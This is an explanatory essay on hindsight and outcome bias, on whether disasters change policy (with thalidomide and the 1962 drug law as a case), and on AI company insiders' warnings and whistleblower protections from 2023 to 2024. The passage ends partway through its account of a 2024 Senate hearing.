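People who read a warning after an accident already know how things ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group received no ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so most of those students were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

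In the version he ran in English, students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. Those who believed the British had won gave the British 57 per cent, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas 38 per cent. He made 24 such comparisons across the different events, and in every one people thought an ending more likely when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

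He also asked the students how relevant each fact was. One fact was that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who were given no ending rated it 4.3 out of 7. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In the same way, a remark about corrosion in a maintenance file can seem more important after an explosion.

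Telling people to ignore the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending, but it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. The third task is the closest to an inquiry's, since investigators have to work out how a situation looked to a manager who did not know how it would end.

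Hindsight also affects memory. Fischhoff describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth in which students predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they tried to remember their predictions. If they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So an engineer who was mildly worried before an accident may sincerely remember having been sure it would happen. A dated memo, such as Boisjoly's, is therefore better evidence of how worried someone was than testimony given after the accident.

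### Does the effect replicate?

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on hindsight bias, but repetitions of these original experiments have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues closely repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60. This standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 from Chen and colleagues' replication of a related experiment with 608 people.

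However, Seda and colleagues (2025, *Hindsight Bias*) repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. They preregistered the replication, meaning they published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They found a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons, but they had not planned that analysis. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication from 2024. Its summary uses nearly the same words as the Brazilian one, so the two may well report the same data.

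The bias therefore seems real but uneven. Short accounts of obscure events are probably a weak test of it, because readers have little reason to care how a nineteenth-century border war ended. A fatal accident might produce a larger effect, but these replications can't show that.

### Judging the decision itself

Someone can know exactly how risky a decision was and still think worse of it because it turned out badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain from a heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of the decision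 on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

The students rated 15 medical cases that differed in outcome or in who made the decision. Decisions that turned out well scored 0.7 points higher on average. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still rated the successful decisions higher.

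Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so the researchers also used simple gambles. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty people rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they thought better of him if they learned the gamble would have failed.

In another of their cases, a woman had a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers but also give a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy patients. A positive result would raise the probability to only about 17 per cent, so the X-ray had costs and risks but could not change the treatment. Students still rated physicians much lower for skipping it. If the woman turned out to have cancer,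 a physician who had skipped the X-ray scored −9.3, compared with 11.2 for one who had ordered it and received a negative result. An official who opens an inquiry into a warning may get similar credit even if no finding could change the decision.

Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered online study of 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The standardised difference between success and failure was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had, both larger than in the original. Since the study used a single story, it provides little evidence of how strong the bias would be when people judge engineers or executives.

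In sharp contrast to the earlier result, most of their participants said that people should take the outcome into account when judging a decision. Only 44 said that they probably or definitely should not, and even those 44 rated the successful decision higher. If most of the public thinks that outcomes should count, an executive who defends himself after a disaster by saying that the odds were reasonable is appealing to a standard that few of his listeners accept.

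### The same memo, before and after a flood

The closest experiment to the situation of an ignored insider comes from law. In most American negligence cases, courts ask whether someone took reasonable care given what they knew at the time. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. A defendant is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

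Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) applied this test to a new drawbridge in an imaginary version of Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay someone to operate the bridge in winter, when no ships used the river. Ice or a loose boat could lodge underneath and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood about $1 million, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent a year.

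Seventy-six Stanford students heard taped evidence with a slide show. On the tape, a civil engineer who worked for the city's disaster commission explained how a flood could happen. He presented a memorandum in which the commission described the danger and recommended considering an operator for the winter. The commission's own chairman attacked him as overzealous. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the bridge's first winter. The rest heard it as a trial after the city had refused to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In one of the two trial versions, the judge also told them to beware of hindsight and to imagine how events might have turned out differently.

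| What the students had to decide | In favour of the precaution |
|---|---|
| **Before the flood: should the city hire an operator?** | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| **After the flood: was the city liable for not hiring one?** | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| **After the flood, with a warning about hindsight** | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Three-quarters of the students who heard the memorandum before the flood decided against acting on a specific warning from a qualified insider. The managers in earlier sections did the same, but the students had no contract or launch date to protect. Most of the students who heard the same memorandum after the flood thought the city had been negligent.

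The students' view of the odds changed less than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski's group averages imply that students put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9 per cent before it happened and 13 per cent afterwards. That shift is modest, but it crosses the 10 per cent line that decided the case, so a little hindsight can lead people to judge a defensible choice negligent when the decision was close.

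The judge's instructions made no detectable difference. In studies that did reduce hindsight bias, participants had to write out reasons events might have gone another way, whereas these students only had to think about it. So simply reminding an inquiry's members about hindsight probably won't help much.

A trial also focuses more on blame than a planning hearing does, and the researchers left out the rule that a plaintiff must prove the case. Both could have widened the difference between the groups. Because everyone heard about the memorandum, the experiment can't show how much the engineer's warning influenced the verdicts. A version with a flood but no memorandum would have helped show whether an ignored warning makes people judge more harshly than a flood alone does.

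### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

The same habit of judging by results affects organisations that have not yet had an accident. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was so narrow that the result was almost no evidence of how well the team had played.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a problem only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew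 that earlier rovers had come through such storms were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same estimate of the risk.

The way a near miss is described seems to affect how people respond to it. In later work with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, they found that people took fewer precautions when a past storm had simply spared them, and more when they heard how close the damage had come. An engineer who reports that a seal was badly burned is therefore likely to get a different response from one who reports that the shuttle landed safely, even though both are describing the same flight.

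A safe result is some evidence of safety, but usually very little. Suppose a manager thinks a launch is equally likely to carry a 1 per cent or a 13 per cent risk of disaster. One safe flight reduces the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 47 per cent, and four reduce it to 37 per cent. If inspectors find damage on a flight that landed safely, and such damage is five times as common when the risk is high, that discovery alone would raise the probability from 50 to 83 per cent. A manager who counts only the safe landing becomes slightly more confident when he should become much more worried. NASA's managers may have made this mistake with the O-rings, although they had also commissioned tests and calculations that seemed to show the damage was tolerable.

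### What an outcome can fairly prove

A disaster is much stronger evidence than a safe flight. If the same undecided manager sees the shuttle destroyed, the probability that the risk was 13 per cent rises from 50 to 93 per cent. People are often right to conclude after an accident that the danger was greater than it had seemed. Fischhoff acknowledged that a judge who had seen several similar wars would be right to learn from the result of another. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of work by Groß and colleagues from 2023, concerns a finding that the bias can appear alongside real learning. People who had learned new facts misremembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they were, but also made better estimates about things they had not yet judged.

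An outcome can also be fair evidence about the people who made the decision. Baron and Hershey noted that if we know nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect that bad decisions led to a space shuttle accident. We usually can't see everything a manager knew, and he may have reasons to hide some of it. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider systematically when an outcome helps show how risky a decision was or how well someone made it. But the outcome becomes weaker evidence as the record gets fuller. Once investigators have the memos, the test results and an account of the meeting, the accident should add little to their view of whether the managers reasoned well.

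The experiments help to explain why a memo that persuaded nobody in July can seem impossible to dismiss the following February, but they cannot show whether the organisation was wrong to proceed. In the flood experiment, the students who judged beforehand may have been the ones who were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that people might underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If so, learning of the flood would have corrected that error as well as introducing another. The students heard that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and had never risen as high as the bridge. A flood generally also required something to lodge under the bridge, so refusing the operator looks reasonable on those numbers.

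Whether managers in a real case were wrong to proceed despite a warning depends on what they knew, what they would have lost by stopping, and how often similar warnings had proved false. Investigators can usually establish the first two, but they can't learn the third from the files of projects that failed.

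## Whether disasters themselves change policy: studies of many events

Officials often do little after a disaster, although people who write about warnings heeded too late usually assume that disasters make officials act. After eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon, for example, Congress passed no new law on drilling safety. Political scientists have compared large numbers of disasters, and their results suggest that a disaster on its own does not reliably lead to new rules.

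### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of how governments come to act on a problem is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, an American political scientist, built on an earlier model of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately and come together unpredictably. He described three "streams" of activity in government. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups.

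Kingdon argued that an issue reaches the government's agenda when a "policy entrepreneur" joins the three streams during a brief opening, or "policy window". According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, policy entrepreneurs spend time, energy and money showing that their preferred solution fits a problem officials are already worried about.

When a chlorine tank bursts, officials start to see corrosion as a problem. But they still need a rule for how often plants should measure tank walls, and enough votes to pass it over the chemical industry's objections. If an engineers' association has had a draft rule ready for years and an election is near, the rule may pass within months. If nobody has a proposal, legislators may hold a hearing and do nothing more.

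Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a model in which a proposal must pass through two windows, one to reach the agenda and another to become law. Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the second window. An accident may therefore lead to a hearing without producing a binding rule.

The way people describe a problem also affects whether officials take it up. Signé cites work by Schiff (2024) on social media and Congress, which found that public discussion of artificial intelligence influenced what members of Congress paid attention to when the discussion concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics.

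Kingdon's framework is popular partly because it is flexible, but that flexibility is also its main weakness. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also report the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Once a law has passed, anyone can look back and find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that seem to have coincided. A real test has to measure all three beforehand, or at least compare cases where a law passed with cases where it didn't.

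### Birkland's earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills

Thomas Birkland took up one part of Kingdon's account, the sudden event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some change the political agenda more than others. Lecture slides on the book, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, list the factors in his model: the amount of media coverage, the deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to discuss the issue, and whether they speak for or against existing policy.

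He also recorded what witnesses talked about when they testified to Congress. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake talked mainly about relief for its victims. When they had no particular earthquake in mind, they talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme that tries to limit the damage from future earthquakes. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief whether or not they had a particular hurricane in mind.

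A standing group of seismologists and engineers had an earthquake programme to defend and improve, so an earthquake gave them a chance to ask for something they already wanted. Apparently no comparable group worked on hurricanes in those years. A hurricane could cause more damage than an earthquake and lead only to a larger relief bill.

Oil spills differ from both because a company owns the oil. Birkland attributed the differences between hazards to the nature of the events and to which groups follow each issue. After a spill, unlike after an earthquake, there is a company to sue and an industry that lobbies. Environmental groups can name the culprit and show photographs of dead birds, while the industry has strong reasons to contain the issue. A spill can therefore produce a louder demand for change than an earthquake, but also organised resistance.

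Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the reactor core partly melted but nobody could photograph the harm, which left far more room to argue about what the accident meant. According to Signé, how clear an event's causes and harms are is one of the conditions that decide whether it opens a window for policy change.

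Birkland's model explains attention, which is an early step towards a rule. He later made a similar criticism in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, writing that his original models had concentrated on the events and had not accounted for the state of the policy and politics streams. Two identical spills could have very different results if Congress had a bill waiting when only one of them happened.

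### A test across 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, asked whether governments that have suffered more from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards do more to prepare for the next ones. They used reports from 85 countries to the United Nations between 2007 and 2015 under an agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government scored its own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive).

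For each country, they calculated

policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

and compared it with the country's disasters in 2007–2011. They counted events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, drawing on a database of 10,976 events since 1970. Some countries have many disasters every year, so the researchers divided each figure by the country's own long-term average. A score of 2 for deaths means that a country's disasters were twice as deadly as usual.

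About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, and remained so after the researchers accounted for income, type of hazard and starting score. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt said that a country's tendency to change did not depend on how developed it was or what kind of disaster struck it.

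Individual countries differed widely from these averages. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average, mostly because of the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and Chile's were about 5.5 times its average. Japan reported no change in its policies, while Chile reported an improvement of 0.85, one of the largest in the study. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest studying such pairs in depth to find out why their results differed.

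They discuss several reasons disasters might not lead to reform. A government that has to rebuild roads and houses has less money and time for prevention. Leaders may also defend the existing system to restore confidence quickly. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The scores are a rough measure, since officials graded their own governments and may have understood the scale differently. The method could also miss a fast response. If a flood struck in 2008 and the government passed a law the next year, the law would raise the country's score for 2007–2011. The researchers used that score as the baseline, so the country would appear to have improved less. The study is good evidence against the idea that worse disasters regularly lead to better national policy within a few years, but weaker evidence about what happens in the first months after a single shocking event.

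### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters give them little credit for it. Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using results from more than 3,000 counties in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself over time to estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party.

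Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote for the president's party, which works out at roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and neither did the damage itself, although the paper cites earlier research in which voters did punish governments for droughts and floods.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. When preparedness spending over two election cycles rose by 1 per cent, damage in the following cycle fell by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so

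saving per extra dollar = (1% × 0.105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) = about $7.37

This covers a single four-year cycle. A levee keeps preventing damage for longer, but it wears out, and future savings are worth less than savings now. The researchers assumed that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its value a year and used an interest rate of 4 per cent. On those assumptions, all the future savings from one dollar spent on preparedness are worth about $15 today.

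The $15 figure is often quoted without its uncertainty. The published margin of error implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the savings in one cycle, and therefore roughly $3 to $27 for the total. Even $3 would be a good return. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the paper notes that the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most useful ones.

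The form of the spending seems to matter more than short memories in explaining why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief that went to a whole community, such as for clearing debris, did not. Short memories are probably not the main reason, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. People may also find it hard to value preparedness because they never see the damage it prevents.

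Safety rules resemble preparedness in both respects. They protect everyone a little without paying anyone directly, and when they work, no disaster happens. An official who acts on an insider's warning before any harm therefore fights an industry for a benefit voters may never notice.

Disasters did change American policy in these years, mainly by shifting it towards relief. Federal disaster officials told the researchers that critics of the government's response to the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards.

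| Federal spending in the three years before the election | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| **Relief per person** | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| **Relief for each dollar of damage** | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| **Preparedness per person, without firefighting grants** | $1.41 | $0.53 |
| **Preparedness per person, with firefighting grants** | $1.41 | $3.55 |

Most of the firefighting grants came after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were meant mainly for dealing with terrorism. Spending on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell as the government's priorities shifted. So a disaster can lead to a large response to one danger while leaving people less protected against another.

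### What a warning adds after the harm

If a disaster draws attention but doesn't determine how officials respond, an earlier warning can influence the result by helping to identify a cause, someone to blame and a remedy. These correspond roughly to Kingdon's problem, politics and policy streams.

Without the engineer's letter, inspectors of the burst chlorine tank have to work out from fragments of steel whether it failed because of corrosion, a bad weld or an operator's mistake. Meanwhile, the company can say that it is too early to draw conclusions. With the letter's measurements of the tank wall, the inspectors know where to look and may save months. But a warning can also mislead investigators, so they still have to check it against the wreckage. David Lochridge worried about the Titan's window as well as its hull, and the window was apparently not what failed.

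The letter also shows that the manager knew of the danger. Once legislators have read a letter asking him to empty the tank, they can treat the burst as the result of somebody's decision rather than bad luck or a fault that nobody could have found. They then ask about management rather than metallurgy, and may consider fines, protection for engineers who report dangers, and a duty to pass such reports to a regulator. The testimony of Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly similarly turned the Challenger inquiry towards the launch decision. But blame can also make a company more determined to resist, especially if an admission could make it lose a lawsuit.

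Supplying a remedy is the hardest part. The engineer asked the manager to empty one tank, but a legislature needs a rule for all tanks, so someone has to decide which plants it covers, how often they must measure and what happens if they don't. Insiders rarely do this work. Signé describes Knaggård's idea of the "problem broker", who persuades others that something is a public problem without necessarily proposing a solution. A problem broker needs persistence, credibility and access to policymakers. Most insiders who give warnings are closer to problem brokers than to policy entrepreneurs. A disaster can give them credibility and access within days, but they still need someone else to have a bill ready.

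An insider's warning probably adds most when the cause of the disaster is unclear. It may change a great deal if the company can plausibly blame bad luck, but it will change little if everyone can see what went wrong, the public has already lost trust in the company, and a new rule is waiting for a vote.

### Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

The sedative thalidomide shows how a warning, a disaster and an existing bill can combine to change policy. The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented the drug in 1954, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug's American licensee applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it.

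The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician it had recently hired. The agency had limited powers, but as Global Health NOW explains, it could refuse a new drug on safety grounds. The company kept sending what it regarded as proof, and Kelsey kept replying that the evidence was not reliable enough. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

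Kelsey worked for the regulator, not the company, but the file gave her knowledge that outsiders lacked. She was in a much stronger position than most insiders who give warnings, because the burden was on the company to show that the drug was safe and she could hold up approval herself.

WETA reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. Truthout, an advocacy news site, reports 10,000 or more in Europe and fewer than 50 in the United States. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug kept it off the market, but the company had given samples to doctors, who passed them on to patients. The American cases Truthout describes came from those samples.

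Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had meanwhile been trying for years to strengthen drug regulation. He chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, and high drug prices were one of his main concerns. Industry lobbying had blocked his bill. On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post ran a front-page article about Kelsey headlined "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, about twelve weeks later.

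This case has all three of Kingdon's streams. The injured children made drug safety an urgent problem, Kefauver had a proposal, and the article aroused public support. Doctors had connected the drug with birth defects by late 1961, so when the article appeared, news of the harm abroad had been available for more than half a year, and Congress still had not passed the bill. The harm had built up gradually in other countries, but the Post's article made it something close to a focusing event for many Americans, who learned of the injuries and their own narrow escape at the same time.

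The law did not match the problem closely. Its best-known provision made companies show "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing law. Other provisions, on testing drugs in people, were more relevant to the samples. But much of the law's content came from a bill that Kefauver had written before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Insiders who hope that a disaster will vindicate them may find that the reform that follows is one somebody else had been waiting to pass.

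Kelsey's caution kept thalidomide off the American market before anyone knew of the birth defects, so in that decision it had force by itself. Her part in the law is harder to isolate. If she had approved the drug, many more American children would have been harmed, and Congress would very likely have passed some drug law anyway. A better comparison is a case in which the company never applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Americans would then have read about a tragedy in Europe, with no near miss at home and no official who had prevented a disaster there. Kefauver's bill might well have made no progress for another year or more.

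On this reading, the harm abroad was necessary for the legislation, and Kelsey's story made the response faster and perhaps larger. In *50 Years Ago*, an article for the FDA, Clarke goes further and says that the legislation might not have been proposed without her and two congressmen. That seems too strong a claim about Kelsey, because Kefauver was campaigning for the legislation before the public knew her name. Elsewhere the FDA says more cautiously that the near disaster "helped to pass a pending bill".

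Near misses often reassure people, as in the experiments on spacecraft and hurricanes. This one alarmed them, presumably because thousands of injured children in other countries showed what Americans had avoided. Harm in one country can therefore lead to a law in another if people see the danger as the same. American legislators saw this easily because an American company had asked to sell the same pill.

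### Company failures and fading attention

Most of the statistical evidence concerns natural hazards, and a failure inside a company could be more or less likely than a natural disaster to change policy. If executives read a memo warning of the danger and ignored it, anger at the company may make a binding rule more likely than the figures for natural hazards suggest. But a company can also hire lobbyists, contest the facts, help to write the rule or offer a voluntary measure in its place. Signé cites a 2025 paper by Khanal and colleagues arguing that large technology companies can influence all three of Kingdon's streams, partly through lobbying and by funding research. If that is right, a disaster at such a company would give its critics an opening, but the company would be unusually well placed to influence the policy that followed.

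Neither Healy and Malhotra nor Nohrstedt and colleagues recorded whether anyone had warned of the disasters beforehand. The claim that a warning amplifies the response therefore depends on individual cases, such as thalidomide and Challenger, and on reasoning about how laws pass. To test it properly, a researcher would have to compare accidents with similar death tolls and coverage, some with a documented warning and some without, and see which led to stricter rules. The researcher would also need to search for warnings in the same way for every accident, because a large inquiry will turn up memos that a small one would miss.

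Policy windows also stay open only briefly, according to *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, an open textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. Kefauver's bill became law only about twelve weeks after the Post's article because he had already written it and argued for it. The main federal rule on blowout preventers came six years after Deepwater Horizon, long after news coverage of the spill had faded.

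## AI insiders' warnings before any major incident, 2023 to mid-2026

American legislators who took up AI safety after 2023 could not point to a disaster like thalidomide. Chatbots had harmed some of their users, but no frontier model had caused a disaster that officials and the public learned of at the same time. Employees of AI companies were already warning that one might, but any force their warnings had in these years did not come from an incident.

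### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had done pioneering research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and underlie today's chatbots. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he thought chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be, mainly because identical copies of a model can learn separately and share the results, as if ten thousand people all knew whatever one of them learned. He also feared that someone like Vladimir Putin might let machines set their own goals.

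Hinton revealed nothing about Google's own systems and called the company "very responsible". He opposed a halt to development, partly because he thought China would take the lead, and said he was an expert on the science, not policy. A specialist who had never worked at Google could have made the same argument, so his argument was closer to an expert's forecast than an insider warning.

Three days later Vice President Harris met the chief executives of four AI companies (The White House, *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Officials had probably arranged such a high-level meeting before Hinton spoke. In July seven companies accepted voluntary safety commitments. When Biden announced them, he listed steps his administration had taken on AI since the previous October (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).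 The highest level of response that year was an executive order in October, which made developers report to the government on their largest models until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hinton may have made all this easier, but the administration was already working on AI, and in March dozens of people in the field had called for a pause.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when it came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. He expected this refusal to lose him shares that made up 85 per cent of his family's net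 worth, according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the shares at nearly $2 million.

On 17 May the news site Vox reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had earned.

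Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sutskever, who left a few days before him, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Outsiders could not tell how much weight to give that reassurance, or the silence of others who had left, because the agreements penalised criticism but not praise. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power over four years.

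The company changed the agreements within a week of the Vox article. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, according to NBC Los Angeles. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces.

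OpenAI's change in how it treated people who left is the clearest case in the period of insiders changing what an AI company did, and it happened without an accident. However, Leike had complained about how OpenAI built its models, which this change did not address. It was an easy concession, and refusing it would have upset staff whom competitors were eager to hire. No official had acted yet. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise also left the law unchanged, so any other company could still propose the same terms.

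### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Hinton and two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

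The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers in question were legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

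- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or to punish critics financially
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, while protecting trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

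They accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once an adequate one existed.

The letter named no model, test or launch. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times interview, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories' explanation, that the agreements they objected to also prevented them from giving details, is plausible, but an official who wanted to act on the letter had nothing to inspect. Engineers at Zimmer and Millstone, by contrast, had pointed regulators to welding records and operators' logs. The signatories could mainly offer evidence that they were not free to talk, which was convincing because the exit agreements had just become public.

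### Letters from Congress and a hearing

Employees made more specific claims in July, telling the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Other insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

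Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), cited press reports based on insiders' accounts and asked him twelve questions, including whether OpenAI still meant to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research and whether government agencies could test its next model before release. On 1 August Charles Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and a list of any requests by employees to speak to federal authorities. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported that a week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan requested information to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary". Insiders clearly triggered these letters, since the members of Congress cited them and there had been no accident. But a letter is a weak response, and its recipient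 can answer it with reassurances.

The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law then held a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, so the senators were already interested in the subject. The insiders added detail about what went on inside the companies.

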